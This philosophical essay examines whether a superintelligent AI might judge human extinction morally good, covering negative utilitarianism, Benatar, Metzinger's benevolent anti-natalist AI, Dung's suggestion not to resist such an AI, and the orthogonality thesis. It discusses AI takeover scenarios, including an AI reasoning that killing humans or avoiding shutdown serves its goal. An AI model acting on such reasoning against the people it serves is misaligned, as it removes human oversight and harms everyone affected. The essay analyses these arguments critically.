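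According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"*, Johan Gustafsson, a critic of negative utilitarianism, concedes that many common objections to the theory have counterparts against traditional utilitarianism. That concession does not show that killing everyone is right, because two theories with the same flaw may both be false.

A mind that accepted negative utilitarianism might still decide to protect humanity. Knutsson points out that if only humans died, there would be more room for suffering wild animals and nobody left to help them. If all sentient life on Earth died, it could evolve again. An AI that someone used to kill everyone might expand into space and create far more sentient beings than it had killed. But humans might also spread suffering through space, which would be a reason not to protect them. Even an AI with traditional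 utilitarian values might use people as raw material for beings that produce happiness more efficiently. So to tell whether a mind would destroy the world, we would need to know not just its values but also what it could do and what would happen afterwards.

### Benatar's asymmetry

Smart's ruler kills people who already exist. David Benatar, a philosopher at the University of Cape Town, is mainly concerned with people who do not exist yet, and argues that coming into existence is always a harm. Benatar, in *Every Conceivable Harm*, rests this on an asymmetry between pleasure and pain, which consists of four claims:

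1. It is bad when somebody feels pain.
2. It is good when somebody feels pleasure.
3. It is good when pain is absent, even if nobody exists to benefit.
4. It is not bad when pleasure is absent, unless somebody is deprived of it.

A woman called Ann feels both pain and pleasure during her life. Her pains are bad, and their absence would have been good if she had never existed. Her pleasures are good, but their absence would not have been bad, because nobody would have missed them. Never existing would therefore have had an advantage for her and no disadvantage, so her parents harmed her by creating her, however happy she is. By the same reasoning, it would have been better if the 100/60 world had never begun, and the same would be true of a world with 100 units of happiness and only one of suffering.

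Benatar argues that the asymmetry explains judgments that most of us already make. We are sad about people who suffer in distant places, but we don't grieve for the happy people who might have lived on an uninhabited planet. We also tend to think that a couple should not have a child who would be miserable, but have no duty to have one who would be happy. Rivka Weinberg's explanation is instead that a miserable child would have interests that its parents had damaged, while a child who is never born has no interests to damage. Benatar replies that if the couple do have the happy child, they will have advanced its interests, and Weinberg needs a reason to leave that outcome out.

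Thaddeus Metz objects that even someone who accepts all four claims has to know how much pleasure and pain a life contains before calling it a harm. Benatar answers that the amounts make no difference, because pleasure gives existence no advantage over non-existence. This is hard to believe, because it means that one pinprick would make an otherwise blissful life a harm to the person who lives it.

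Even if the asymmetry is correct, it does not justify using the weapon. The fourth claim makes an exception for pleasures whose absence deprives somebody, and the weapon would deprive people who are already alive of the rest of theirs. Benatar also thinks that a life far from worth starting can still be worth continuing. Crooked Timber's *Better Never to Have Been* (2008), a blog post about his book of that name, reports his view that there is a strong moral reason to bring about human extinction, but only by permissible means, such as choosing not to have children or choosing to have abortions, and not by murder or forced abortion.

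Suppose that people alive now will have 30 of the 100 units of happiness and 20 of the 60 units of suffering. If they all chose to have no children, 40 units of suffering would never occur, and nobody would be deprived of the other 70 units of happiness. A benevolent mind that agreed with Benatar would try to persuade people to make this choice, but his argument would give it no reason to kill them.

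### Metzinger's benevolent superintelligence

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger applies similar ideas to an AI in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)* (2017). Anti-natalism is the view that coming into existence is bad, or that people should not have children. Metzinger imagines a superintelligence that people accept as an authority on ethics as well as science. It fully respects the values that humans gave it, including their wish for all sentient beings to be happy.

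The AI then studies these beings and discovers that they suffer much more than they realise, and that the good in their lives almost never even balances the bad. It also notices that suffering has an urgency that joy lacks. People already sense this, since they think it more important to help someone in pain than to make a happy person happier. The AI infers that people unknowingly value minimising suffering even more than maximising happiness. As nobody can suffer from not existing, it concludes that non-existence would be best for all future self-conscious beings on Earth. Humans cannot accept this because of what Metzinger calls existence bias, an evolved tendency to do almost anything to go on existing.

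Metzinger claims only that this could happen without contradiction, not that it will. In the essay, the AI "decides to act benevolently" and doesn't kill anyone. He later imagines it gently trying to persuade people to end their history peacefully, and thinks they would declare war on it.

He also admits that the AI's discovery about suffering might be false, or that people might be able to make it false. Meditation, new drugs or changes to the brain could make their lives worth living, perhaps with the AI's help. In the 100/60 world, this would mean reducing the 60 instead of giving up the 100. Smart's ruler had only a weapon, but a superintelligence should have many more options, so ending the world is less likely to be the best one. Metzinger answers that wild animals would still suffer, and that even a superintelligence probably couldn't free them.

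In *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, published on the blog of a research group that works on reducing suffering, Lukas Gloor doubts that the scenario has a definite outcome. He argues that there is probably no uniquely correct way to teach an AI ethics, so its creators would have to make judgment calls. If they made it infer values from people's choices, it would see people choosing to live and could never conclude that this was a bias. If they made it work out what better informed and more consistent people would want, there would be many ways to do that, with different results. Two AIs carefully built to be benevolent might therefore reach opposite verdicts without either making a mistake.

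Gloor thinks existence bias is a useful idea, but he objects that Metzinger leaves out people's life goals. A bias is a tendency to get something wrong. Benatar cites psychological research suggesting that people remember pleasant experiences disproportionately, and someone who overrates her life for this reason has made an error that evidence could correct. But if another woman knows exactly how painful her life is and still wants to live long enough to bring up her children, it isn't clear what she has got wrong.

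### Objections to ending the world

Perhaps ending the world would violate people's rights even if the result were better. The ethics website Socrethics describes philosophers who add human rights to negative utilitarianism as a side constraint, a limit on what anyone may do to reduce suffering. Such a limit also explains why a surgeon may not kill one patient to give her organs to five others. People can waive a right by consenting, as the dying patient did when he asked his doctor for a lethal injection. But Smart's ruler would need consent from everyone on Earth, including small children, who cannot give it.

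A right not to be killed is a weaker objection to letting the world end than to destroying it. In *Pessimism about the Future*, the philosopher Roger Crisp imagines that an asteroid is about to destroy all sentient life on Earth and only you can deflect it. He argues that it would be reasonable not to. Even someone who believes we have special duties to friends and family might think we must sacrifice their interests to prevent terrible harm to strangers. Most people would be appalled by someone who could have deflected the asteroid but didn't, though they could not accuse him of killing anyone.

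People also want to go on living, and a utilitarian can take account of this by counting satisfied desires instead of pleasant feelings. A novelist who dies painlessly in her sleep never feels frustrated, but her desire to finish her book goes unsatisfied. In *Exit Duty Generator*, Häyry (2023) revises negative utilitarianism in a related way, basing it on needs instead of pleasure and pain to avoid a duty to end all sentient life. However, frustrated desires can also count in favour of ending the world, because if nobody else is born, no future person's desires will be frustrated.

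Another objection is that ending the world is irreversible, so a mind that could be mistaken has a reason to wait and keep the choice open. How strong this reason is depends on how sure the mind is and whether it expects to learn anything by waiting.

Suppose the 100 units of happiness and 60 of suffering are spread evenly over a century. The mind gives an 80% probability to the view that only suffering matters and 20% to the view that total happiness minus suffering matters. Ending the world now would be 60 units better than leaving it alone on the first view and 40 units worse on the second, so the expected gain is 0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 40, or 40. If the mind waits a year and learns nothing, the expected gain falls to 39.6. But if it finds out during that year which view is right, it will end the world only if the first view is right, so the expected gain is 0.8 × 59.4, or about 47.5. Waiting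 is better if the mind has more than about a 5% chance of finding out within the year.

If the mind starts out 99% sure, it gains nothing by waiting, even if it is certain to learn the answer. Irreversibility therefore restrains a mind that has doubts much more than a confident one. The calculation also assumes that a unit on one moral view is worth the same as a unit on the other. That is open to dispute, partly because, as Crisp notes, judgments about the overall value of the future are highly contested and may be imprecise or even indeterminate. He thinks it is reasonable to be agnostic about whether the future will be good, and no less reasonable to be pessimistic.

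Finally, many people would say that a moral theory must be false if it implies that we should kill everyone, and Smart's objection works this way. Crisp thinks an implication shouldn't count against a principle merely because it is counter-intuitive. He wants critics to supply general principles that support their judgment, and he suspects that many of them simply prefer the world they are used to. He asks them to imagine that they could prevent the creation of a new world with billions of excruciating lives and billions of excellent ones. If they would hesitate to let that world be created, perhaps they should be less confident that ours should be saved.

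Crisp's own case for pessimism depends on the example of an hour of torture by electric shock. He finds it at least as reasonable to say that no amount of happiness could outweigh that hour as to say that some amount could. If no amount could, and the 60 units of suffering include such an hour, then raising the 100 units of happiness to a million still wouldn't outweigh the suffering.

But this is also an intuition about a particular case. If intuitions about torture can support a theory, intuitions about killing everyone can count against one, and we have to ask which are more reliable. As Crisp points out, most people who judge how bad torture is have never experienced it. But everyone who judges whether humanity should survive is human, and so may be biased toward survival.

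### Whether to resist a justified extinction

The philosopher Leonard Dung argues that a superintelligence could have bad goals. In a footnote to *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, he adds that a morally adequate superintelligence might cause human extinction if extinction were morally good, and that "in this case we probably ought not to resist it".

Müller and Cannon make a similar exception. They write that if ending the human species were the most ethical course of action, we should probably not call it a risk. They think there are some arguments that extinction is ethically best, for instance in an evolutionary framework, though they do not advocate this view. They add that a superintelligence might come to hold it, and that acting on it might not harm any humans.

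A simple argument supports Dung's footnote. If extinction is the right outcome once we take everything into account, including our wish to live, then resisting can only make things worse. A passenger on a sinking ship may have no right to stop the captain from flooding his compartment if that is the only way to save everybody else.

The footnote moves rather quickly, though, from extinction being good to our having no right to resist. An outcome can be good even if it would be wrong to bring it about. It might be better overall if one patient died and his organs saved five others, but he may surely fight off a surgeon who tries to take them. Many people also think morality permits us to give our own lives extra weight. If so, it might be right for the AI to end the world and permissible for us to try to stop it.

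In practice, people will have to respond to an AI's claim that extinction is good without knowing whether it is true. Suppose that only one in a thousand AIs that make this claim is correct, and people cannot tell which. They should resist all of them, even though this will be a mistake in one case out of a thousand. Resisting also leaves them free to keep listening and give in later.

Gloor suggests we might accept such a verdict if the AI could persuade us by argument, without trickery. If it could not, we would have to decide whether to trust the way we had built it or our own view of which outcomes are unacceptable. People who had been persuaded would have little reason to resist, so Dung's advice would matter mainly when the AI was right but could not convince anyone. In those cases, people would have the least reason to believe it.

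### What every intelligent being would have to accept

For every intelligent being to end the world for moral reasons, the value behind the decision would have to be true or shared by all of them. They would all have to be able to discover that this value requires ending the world. The discovery would have to motivate them, and nothing else could outweigh that motive. The table shows how far each argument meets these conditions.

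| Argument | True or shared value | Discoverable | Motivating | Not outweighed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart | No, he rejects the value | Yes, for anyone who accepts the value | Not discussed | Not discussed |
| Benatar | Yes, if the asymmetry is true | Yes, but only that nobody should have children | Not discussed | No, he rules out murder |
| Metzinger | No, the AI gets its values from humans | Yes, for a superintelligence | Yes, because the AI is altruistic | Only for the AI, since humans want to live |
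| Knutsson | No, he compares rival values | Depends on what happens afterwards | Not discussed | Perhaps not, given reasons to compromise |
| Crisp | Perhaps, but rejecting it is also reasonable | Perhaps, though suffering is hard to judge | Not discussed | Perhaps not, given duties to friends and family |

Benatar makes the strongest claim about truth, since he calls his asymmetry "a fundamental moral truth". But it implies only that people should stop having children.

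Metzinger's AI acts on its conclusion because it is already altruistic, so we can't draw conclusions about a superintelligent sadist from the scenario. He also rejects the idea that there are moral facts for every mind to discover. Even if there are such facts, knowing them might not motivate a mind that did not already care.

Knutsson's comparison suggests that even benevolent minds could disagree. A negative utilitarian and a traditional utilitarian could both want the best for everyone, know the same facts and make no errors. Offered the four options for the 100/60 world, the negative utilitarian would end it and the traditional utilitarian would replace everyone with a larger population.

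Crisp concedes that our survival counts to some extent against pessimism. If advanced civilisations tend to discover the moral truth, and the truth is that worlds like ours should not exist, one of them might have destroyed us by now. This evidence is weak, because there may be no such civilisation close enough to reach us.

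## Whether intelligence and final goals can vary independently

A mind that did not care about suffering would have little reason to act on the arguments for ending the world. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis implies that such a mind might not acquire the right values even if it were highly intelligent, though many people expect that it would.

### What Bostrom claims

Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as two perpendicular ("orthogonal") axes of a graph, where each point is a possible artificial agent. His thesis is that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". The thesis doesn't depend on the graph, so it could hold even if Müller and Cannon are right to doubt that either intelligence or goals fit on a single line.

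Bostrom's examples include an AI that only wants to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and one that wants to calculate the digits of pi for ever. He thinks we find such minds hard to imagine because all the minds we know are so alike. Even people who seem as different as the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill had nearly identical brains. An intelligent alien would probably still care about food, injury and offspring, because it would have evolved, but an AI need not care about any of these.

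The thesis concerns skill at planning, not reflective intelligence. Bostrom chose this narrow sense of intelligence because it matters most for predicting what a system would do. A mind that fell short of a philosopher's standard of rationality could still be very powerful.

The thesis draws partly on the philosopher David Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. A woman who believes that the last train leaves at ten will hurry only if she also wants to catch it. If Hume was right, a superintelligence could learn everything about good and bad and still want only paperclips.

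Bostrom thinks the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs motivate by themselves. An agent might have another desire strong enough to override them, or it might become extremely intelligent without acquiring those beliefs. It might also be so unlike us that it has nothing we would recognise as beliefs and desires. Some moral realists and internalists would dispute this, and Dung defends the thesis against them.

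### One search for three goals

The usual picture behind the thesis divides an agent into two parts. One part searches the available actions and predicts their outcomes, and the other assigns each outcome a value. The agent takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.

Suppose a chess program has to choose one move in a game that a human partner will then finish. It predicts how the game would end after each of three candidate moves. A program whose goal is to win values a win at 1, a draw at 0 and a loss at −1. One whose goal is to lose reverses these values, and one whose goal is to draw values a draw at 1 and any other result at 0.

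| Move | Win | Draw | Loss | Value if it wants to win | Value if it wants to lose | Value if it wants a draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.30 |
| Swap queens | 30% | 50% | 20% | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.50 |
| Give away a rook | 5% | 15% | 80% | −0.75 | 0.75 | 0.15 |

In a given position, a chess program might attack if its goal is to win, give away a rook if its goal is to lose, and swap queens if its goal is to draw. Its predictions about where each move leads are the same in all three cases. A better search would make those predictions more accurate, which would make the program better at achieving any of the three goals.

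The example works because a programmer could write the two parts separately. Suppose instead that a program learned chess by playing millions of games against itself, with a reward for winning. It would have learned much more about the positions that good players reach than about those that arise when both sides are trying to lose. If somebody reversed its goal, it would probably play worse until it had practised. So the first example shows that intelligence and goals can be separate, but not that they are in every mind.

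### Armstrong's three steps

Bostrom argues for the thesis only briefly. His Oxford colleague Stuart Armstrong makes a longer case in *General Purpose Intelligence*. In an earlier draft with the same title, Armstrong says he is writing mainly for philosophers. He wants those who assume that a clever enough AI would work out the right morality to give positive arguments for their view.

Armstrong concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent whose goal is to be much less efficient will not stay intelligent for long, and it is hard to see how it could have become intelligent. He therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, as well as goals too complex for the agent to use, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to write down. Bostrom makes similar exceptions and adds that a very unintelligent system might not have enough memory for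 complex motives. These exceptions don't rule out cruelty or an obsession with paperclips, because those goals are simple and don't refer to the agent's intelligence.

Armstrong first argues that highly intelligent agents with almost any goal could exist, whether or not anyone could build them. He starts from AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined mathematically. AIXI pursues whatever reward signal someone gives it, and does so at least as well as any other agent, up to a finite constant. No computer could run AIXI, but Armstrong imagines giving a similar super-agent the task of designing an agent that could exist in our world and serve the same goal. The resulting agent would be as good at achieving that goal as anything in our world could be.

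However, someone who thinks that great intelligence excludes cruelty could reply that even a perfect designer would find only mediocre agents with cruel goals. Armstrong answers that this person would have to believe that a human society desperate to build an efficient agent with a cruel goal would fail, even with a million years and huge resources. They would also have to believe that neither training nor evolution could produce such an agent, and that the society itself could not pursue the goal effectively, since Armstrong counts a society as an agent. He thinks this last claim contradicts everything we know about human nature.

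He then argues that if people can build AIs as capable as an average human, they can give those AIs an extremely wide range of goals. That range includes any goal that even one human has had, because an upload of that person would have it too. Humans have included saints, serial killers and crowds who enjoyed watching torture. Armstrong also describes an "anti-agent", whose only goal is to frustrate somebody else's plans, even after that person has died, and vengeful people already come close to this.

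Instrumental goals further extend the range of goals an intelligent mind can pursue. A man with a gun to his head will walk dogs, solve equations or put sharks into tanks if the gunman tells him to, and he is no less intelligent for doing so. Armstrong suggests building the gunman and the victim into one machine. A simple component would measure progress towards some goal and threaten to erase the rest of the machine, which would be intelligent and want above all to survive. The machine as a whole would then pursue that goal. This would work only as long as the intelligent part could not disable the simple one, which is more plausible for a human-level AI than for a superintelligence.

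Armstrong thinks the thesis is most vulnerable for superintelligences, because the process that creates one might be able to produce only some goals. The superintelligences we create might be unable to have large categories of goals, which he calls incompleteness. Or they might all end up with goals from the same small set, which he calls convergence.

He suspects that convergence sounds plausible mainly because of how people phrase it. Many would agree that all rational beings would follow the same morality, but few would agree that all "superefficient algorithms" would carry out the same task. He repeats an online commenter's question about how good at chess a computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. Convergence would also have to occur even when designers tried to prevent it. A gang building a superintelligent accomplice would do all it could to stop the machine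 from caring about morality, and every such attempt would have to fail.

Armstrong also imagines an oracle, a superintelligent AI that gives accurate answers to questions about the world. A human-level AI with any goal could ask the oracle what each available action would lead to and choose the one that best served its goal. Together they would amount to a superintelligence with that goal, so anyone who denies the thesis must also deny that such an oracle is possible.

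A believer in convergence might accept this but argue that if great intelligence brings moral motives with it, an oracle would have them too, and might refuse to answer a murderer's questions. Armstrong replies that every superintelligence must be able to predict the results of its actions, and that it would be odd if only minds with certain goals could have this skill. But an oracle that refuses to answer still has the skill, and Armstrong's argument works only if the oracle is willing to answer as well as able to.

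Armstrong grants that he has not proved the thesis for agents that we could build. He defends a weaker claim about these agents, that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on their final goals. In the draft he made a stronger claim, that people who could build human-level AIs could build them "with any goal". He also grants that his argument against incompleteness is weaker than his argument against convergence.

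### Possible minds and likely minds

The thesis is only about which minds are possible, so it leaves open which are common. Suppose 95 of 100 highly intelligent minds are benevolent and 5 are not. This is consistent with the thesis, which allows for both kinds. But intelligence might be a good predictor of benevolence.

Whether high intelligence is evidence of benevolence depends on how common benevolence is among less intelligent minds. Suppose that 95 of 100 highly intelligent minds are benevolent, and 60 of 100 minds of ordinary intelligence are. If we pick one of the 200 at random, there is a 77.5% chance that it is benevolent, and learning that it is highly intelligent raises the chance to 95%. But if 95 of the ordinary minds were benevolent too, learning that a mind was highly intelligent wouldn't change the chance that it was benevolent.

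The thesis would be equally true if 5 out of 100 highly intelligent minds were benevolent and the other 95 were not. It therefore gives no probabilities, and by itself it doesn't show that a superintelligence would probably be hostile.

If a superintelligence could have almost any final goal, then one could want to harm people, so not every sufficiently intelligent being must be benign. Another could want above all to keep the world and everyone in it safe, and could be intelligent enough not to destroy them by accident, so not every sufficiently intelligent being must be destructive either.

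Someone who believes only that every superintelligence humans actually build will be destructive can still accept the thesis.

Even a strong tendency towards benevolence might not make us safe. If people built ten highly intelligent minds, and each independently had a 95% chance of being benevolent, the chance that all ten were benevolent would be about 60% (0.95^10).

To estimate probabilities like these, we need other evidence. Bostrom suggests considering what the designers want and how competent they are, or whether the mind is a copy of a human one. He also thinks we can make some predictions without knowing an agent's final goals, because certain instrumental goals would serve almost any of them. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in this idea as it applies to power, but concludes that it may not help much with prediction, because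 we can't always tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing something about what it wants. He thinks the idea is more useful for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

### Müller and Cannon's objection

According to Müller and Cannon, the standard argument that AI threatens human survival combines the thesis with a claim about superintelligence:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
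2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI threatens the survival of humanity.

They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. A superintelligence would escape our control because it could do virtually everything we can do, only much better. That includes reflecting on our goals, so the first premise is about reflective intelligence. But the second premise is true only of skill at pursuing a goal the agent already has. If the premises are about different kinds of intelligence, the conclusion does not follow from them.

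Someone might try to repair the argument by using the narrow sense throughout. In response, Müller and Cannon imagine a program that plays the board game Go far better than any existing one. It threatens nobody as long as it considers only moves on the board. It becomes dangerous only if it considers its wider situation and realises, for example, that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. But they argue that a program capable of these thoughts should also be able to think that some things are more important than winning at Go. They find it arbitrary to suppose that it would have the dangerous thoughts and not the ethical ones.

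They compare the two kinds of intelligence to a foot soldier, who finds good ways to follow orders, and a general, who has to keep deciding which goals matter now. The general may even choose to lose a battle to win the war. This example supports their argument less than it seems to, because the general gives up an instrumental goal and keeps her final one. The program could do the same without ever questioning whether it should win at Go.

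The mathematician Olle Häggström replied to them in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goals, and thinks it sometimes would. But he argues that it would have to judge any new goal by the goal it already had. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible might consider preserving ecosystems instead, but it would judge the change by its effect on paperclips and usually reject it, like the AI that wanted only green cars.

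Häggström allows for exceptions. He imagines that a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maker and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If it refuses, its captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If it obeys, its captor will create and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. The paperclip maker obeys because doing so results in more paperclips. Bostrom mentions another exception, an agent that has a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent motivated by compassion.

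Häggström also answers the objection that the Go program seems unable to have certain thoughts. The program could certainly consider whether killing everyone is bad, since humans can. But it might not conclude that it is, just as it would not conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. Greater intelligence makes a mind less likely to accept something false. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go" to this program, then the claim that killing everyone is bad is false whenever the number of wins stays the same.

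Müller and Cannon could object that this settles the question by definition, since most people don't mean anything about Go when they call killing bad. Häggström raises this objection himself, recognises that the answer may depend on whether moral realism is true, and leaves some issues unsettled.

His reply to the evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors has a similar problem. Lindenfors asked why the paperclip maker could not work out that ecosystems are more valuable and switch to preserving them. Häggström answered that if it did, its final goal had never been to make paperclips, but to make paperclips until it found something worthier. But under this definition, no agent could ever give up a final goal for a better one. The definition therefore cannot help us predict whether an AI that has made paperclips for years will continue.

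Still, Häggström seems right that the argument for existential risk requires only skill at planning, if that skill is broad enough. A program that foresees someone turning it off must understand something about people, but it doesn't have to care about them. Müller and Cannon show that the thesis doesn't automatically extend to reflective intelligence. A mind that can judge its goals by a standard other than those goals might be unable to keep some of them.

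*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) similarly distinguishes intelligence, which is used to pursue a goal, from wisdom, which is used to question whether the goal is worth pursuing. It argues that the two are different because Bostrom's thesis would be false if intelligence implied wisdom. This argument will not persuade anyone who thinks enough intelligence brings wisdom, because they can reject the thesis for that reason.

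### Taylor's obliqueness thesis

Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks goals are neither independent of intelligence nor fixed by it. In *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024), she borrows two versions of orthogonality from Yudkowsky. The weak version is that arbitrarily intelligent agents can exist with any kind of goal. The strong version adds that a goal makes an intelligent agent harder to create only to the extent that the goal itself is harder to compute. The opposite extreme, which she calls diagonality, is that final goals tend to converge to a single point as intelligence increases.

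Taylor rejects both diagonality and strong orthogonality. In her view, minds tend to change their goals as they become more intelligent, but they do not all end up with the same ones. For example, animals need sufficiently complex brains to be social, so simpler animals are unlikely to have the values that social animals have, and an animal that can't do mathematics won't care about elegant proofs.

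Learning can also change the concepts a mind uses to express its goals. Someone who wants to act freely may study physics and become unsure what that would mean. A superintelligence might have a similar problem with paperclips if no concept in its understanding of the world clearly matched them. Taylor knows of no satisfactory way to translate old goals into new concepts.

She also doubts that we can cleanly separate what an agent wants from what it believes. Suppose that carrying an umbrella is worth 4 to Maria if it rains and −2 if it doesn't, and that leaving it at home is worth 0. She thinks there is a 1/2 chance of rain, so the expected value of carrying it is

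1/2 × 4 − 1/2 × 2 = 1.

Tom thinks there is a 2/3 chance of rain, but he cares only half as much as Maria about what happens when it rains. For him the expected value is

2/3 × 2 − 1/3 × 2 = 2/3.

Maria and Tom both carry umbrellas. If Tom's beliefs and values always differ from Maria's in this way, his expected value for any option will be two-thirds of hers, so they will always make the same choices. Nobody could tell from their behaviour that their beliefs and values differ. Taylor argues that if beliefs and values are interchangeable like this, and beliefs depend on intelligence, then values probably do too. She doesn't regard this as her best argument, and it proves less than she wants, because Maria and Tom may still want different things even if an observer can't detect it.

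Taylor guesses that the angle between intelligence and values is about 3 degrees, which is close to full convergence, though she isn't sure what question she is answering. One reader suggested 60 degrees instead. He or she also thought that Taylor's arguments don't refute weak orthogonality, and that we are far from knowing how likely each method of building agents is to produce each goal.

Taylor's view bears more on which minds are likely than on which are possible. She thinks something like a paperclip maximiser probably could exist, so her view does not support the claim that every intelligent being is benign. But if minds tend to change their goals in a particular direction as they become more intelligent, intelligence does predict something about goals, though she does not claim that this direction is benevolence.

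*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) is more critical of Bostrom's thesis, dismissing the paperclip scenario as highly unrealistic because it assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. Decision theory makes the same assumption when it treats what an agent knows and what it wants as independent variables, as in the chess example. The paper argues that evolved organisms learn what they need to know to survive and flourish, which makes their intelligence "inherently value-laden".

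This is a good reason to doubt that an evolved animal would devote its life to paperclips, but a weaker reason to doubt that engineers could build a machine that did. Bostrom could agree with the first point, since he expects evolved aliens to have many familiar motives. Values that help an organism survive need not be benevolent, because a predator that learns to hunt better is also learning what it needs.

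## Arguments that greater intelligence makes goals better

The simplest argument that a superintelligence would be benevolent is that it would know that killing people is wrong, and would therefore not want to do it. Anyone who expects benevolence needs an argument of this kind, because greater ability doesn't by itself improve a mind's goals. For example, a predator that learns to hunt better has no reason to spare its prey.

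### Moral truths that a superintelligence would know

Häggström (2019), in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, examines several objections to the theory of AI goals that Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro developed. One of them starts from moral realism. Dung reconstructs it roughly as follows:

1. Some moral claims are true, whatever anyone thinks of them.
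2. Minds can come to know these truths, so a superintelligence would know them.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something has some motivation to do it.
4. Therefore, a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally.

Häggström calls the objections to Bostrom that he examines "far from conclusive", and thinks they justify only some caution about predictions based on the theory.

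The assumptions are fairly popular among experts, though. Dung cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey, the largest survey of professional philosophers. Among metaethicists, who study the nature of morality, about 65% accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26% towards anti-realism. About 41% accepted or leaned towards moral internalism, the third premise, and 45% towards externalism. The survey had no question on whether anyone can know moral truths, but Dung thinks few philosophers now take seriously the view that no one can.

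The argument requires both realism and internalism. If opinions on the two were unrelated, about 27% of metaethicists (0.65 × 0.41) would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than other philosophers to be externalists, so the real share is probably smaller. This is plausible, because someone who thinks moral facts are independent of us can easily believe that a person could know them and not care.

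Many internalists also hold a weaker view than the argument requires. Some think that moral judgments motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational. A severely depressed man might judge that he ought to visit his mother in hospital and feel no inclination to go. It is hard to say what "psychologically normal" would mean for a superintelligence, so we can't infer from this kind of internalism whether its moral judgments would motivate it.

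In his main reply, Dung grants the strong version, in which moral judgments motivate everyone. He argues that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgment, and does not predict how a mind will behave after learning some moral facts. A professor of moral philosophy might write excellent papers on ethics and give her friends wise advice, but have no motivation to follow any of it. Internalists usually accept that such a person, whom philosophers call an amoralist, could exist. They deny only that she sincerely judges that she ought to do what she recommends. Perhaps she uses "ought" to mean what other people call right, or perhaps she has not fully grasped the concept.

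A superintelligence could be in the same position. It might say that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips without hesitating. Internalism implies that it was not making a sincere moral judgment, but does not imply that it would stop, which Dung calls "not comforting."

An internalist could answer that this machine doesn't really know that killing is wrong, so it lacks some knowledge and is not a superintelligence. But the missing knowledge would make no difference to its plans. Similarly, a machine that could predict exactly which jokes will make people laugh, but found nothing funny, might not fully understand humour, yet it could still win comedy-writing competitions. *The domain of orthogonality* quotes a passage in which Bostrom allows for a mind of this kind, which is flawless at working out how to get what it wants but lacks some faculty it would need to comprehend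 moral facts fully.

A more modest argument avoids these difficulties by claiming only that a superintelligence would probably be moral. According to *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false*, an online post, intelligent agents tend to have true beliefs, including true moral beliefs, and believing that something is wrong is a good reason and motive not to do it. Other motives could sometimes outweigh this one. One reader objected that the strength of these tendencies is unknown, and that combining several of them does not show that a superintelligence would probably be moral.

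For example, suppose, with invented numbers, that a superintelligence has a 90% chance of reaching the correct view about killing people. If it does, there is a 70% chance that this view gives it any motive at all, and if so, a 70% chance that the motive outweighs its others. Each step is more likely than not, but the chance that all three happen is only 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 44%. The machine might still leave people alone for some other reason. If the tendencies are much stronger than in this example, the argument works, so the disagreement is mostly about how strongly moral beliefs would motivate a mind very different from ours.

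### Whether reason can reject a final goal

That disagreement goes back to the eighteenth century. The Oxford University Press blog post *What might superintelligences value?* (2015) contrasts Hume with the philosopher Immanuel Kant. On Hume's view, someone whose beliefs don't fit the world should change her beliefs. If the world doesn't fit her desires, she has a reason to change the world, but reasoning cannot show that she should have wanted something else. Followers of Kant think some things are worth wanting and others are not, so a rational mind that learns more should sometimes change its desires.

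As a reader of the post pointed out, Hume thought that facts can change what we want. Someone who wants to drink a glass of gin will stop wanting to if they learn that it contains petrol. But drinking the gin is an instrumental goal, and the final goal, perhaps a pleasant evening, stays the same. The dispute is about whether reasoning could also make someone give up a final goal.

Kant thought that a fully rational being would also be fully moral. Someone who agrees with him could argue as follows:

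1. Some final goals are irrational, however skilfully an agent pursues them.
2. More intelligent minds are more rational.
3. More rational minds are less likely to keep irrational goals.
4. Therefore, more intelligent minds are less likely to keep irrational goals.

The argument's weak point is the claim that more intelligent minds are more rational. If being rational means planning well, the claim is nearly true by definition, but a mind can plan well without recognizing which final goals are irrational. If being rational includes caring about the right things, as Kant's view may require, a mind could become much better at planning without becoming more rational.

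The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* (2023), tries to show that the two kinds of rationality go together. He uses Parfit's example of a man who does not care about pain on future Tuesdays. If this man were fully rational, he would realise that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is, and would start to care about pain on Tuesdays too. Similarly, Bentham's Bulldog argues, a mind vastly more intelligent than the mathematician John von Neumann would realise that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not. After considering objections, he gives Bostrom's thesis about a 50% chance of being true.

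Parfit's example supports this argument less than it seems to. The man he describes has no false beliefs. He knows that an operation on Tuesday will hurt more than one on Wednesday, that he will be the one in pain, and that Tuesday is just part of a conventional calendar. If his preference is irrational anyway, then a mind can know all the relevant facts and still have an irrational preference. So we cannot assume that greater intelligence would remove it, because it did not come from ignorance or a mistake in his planning.

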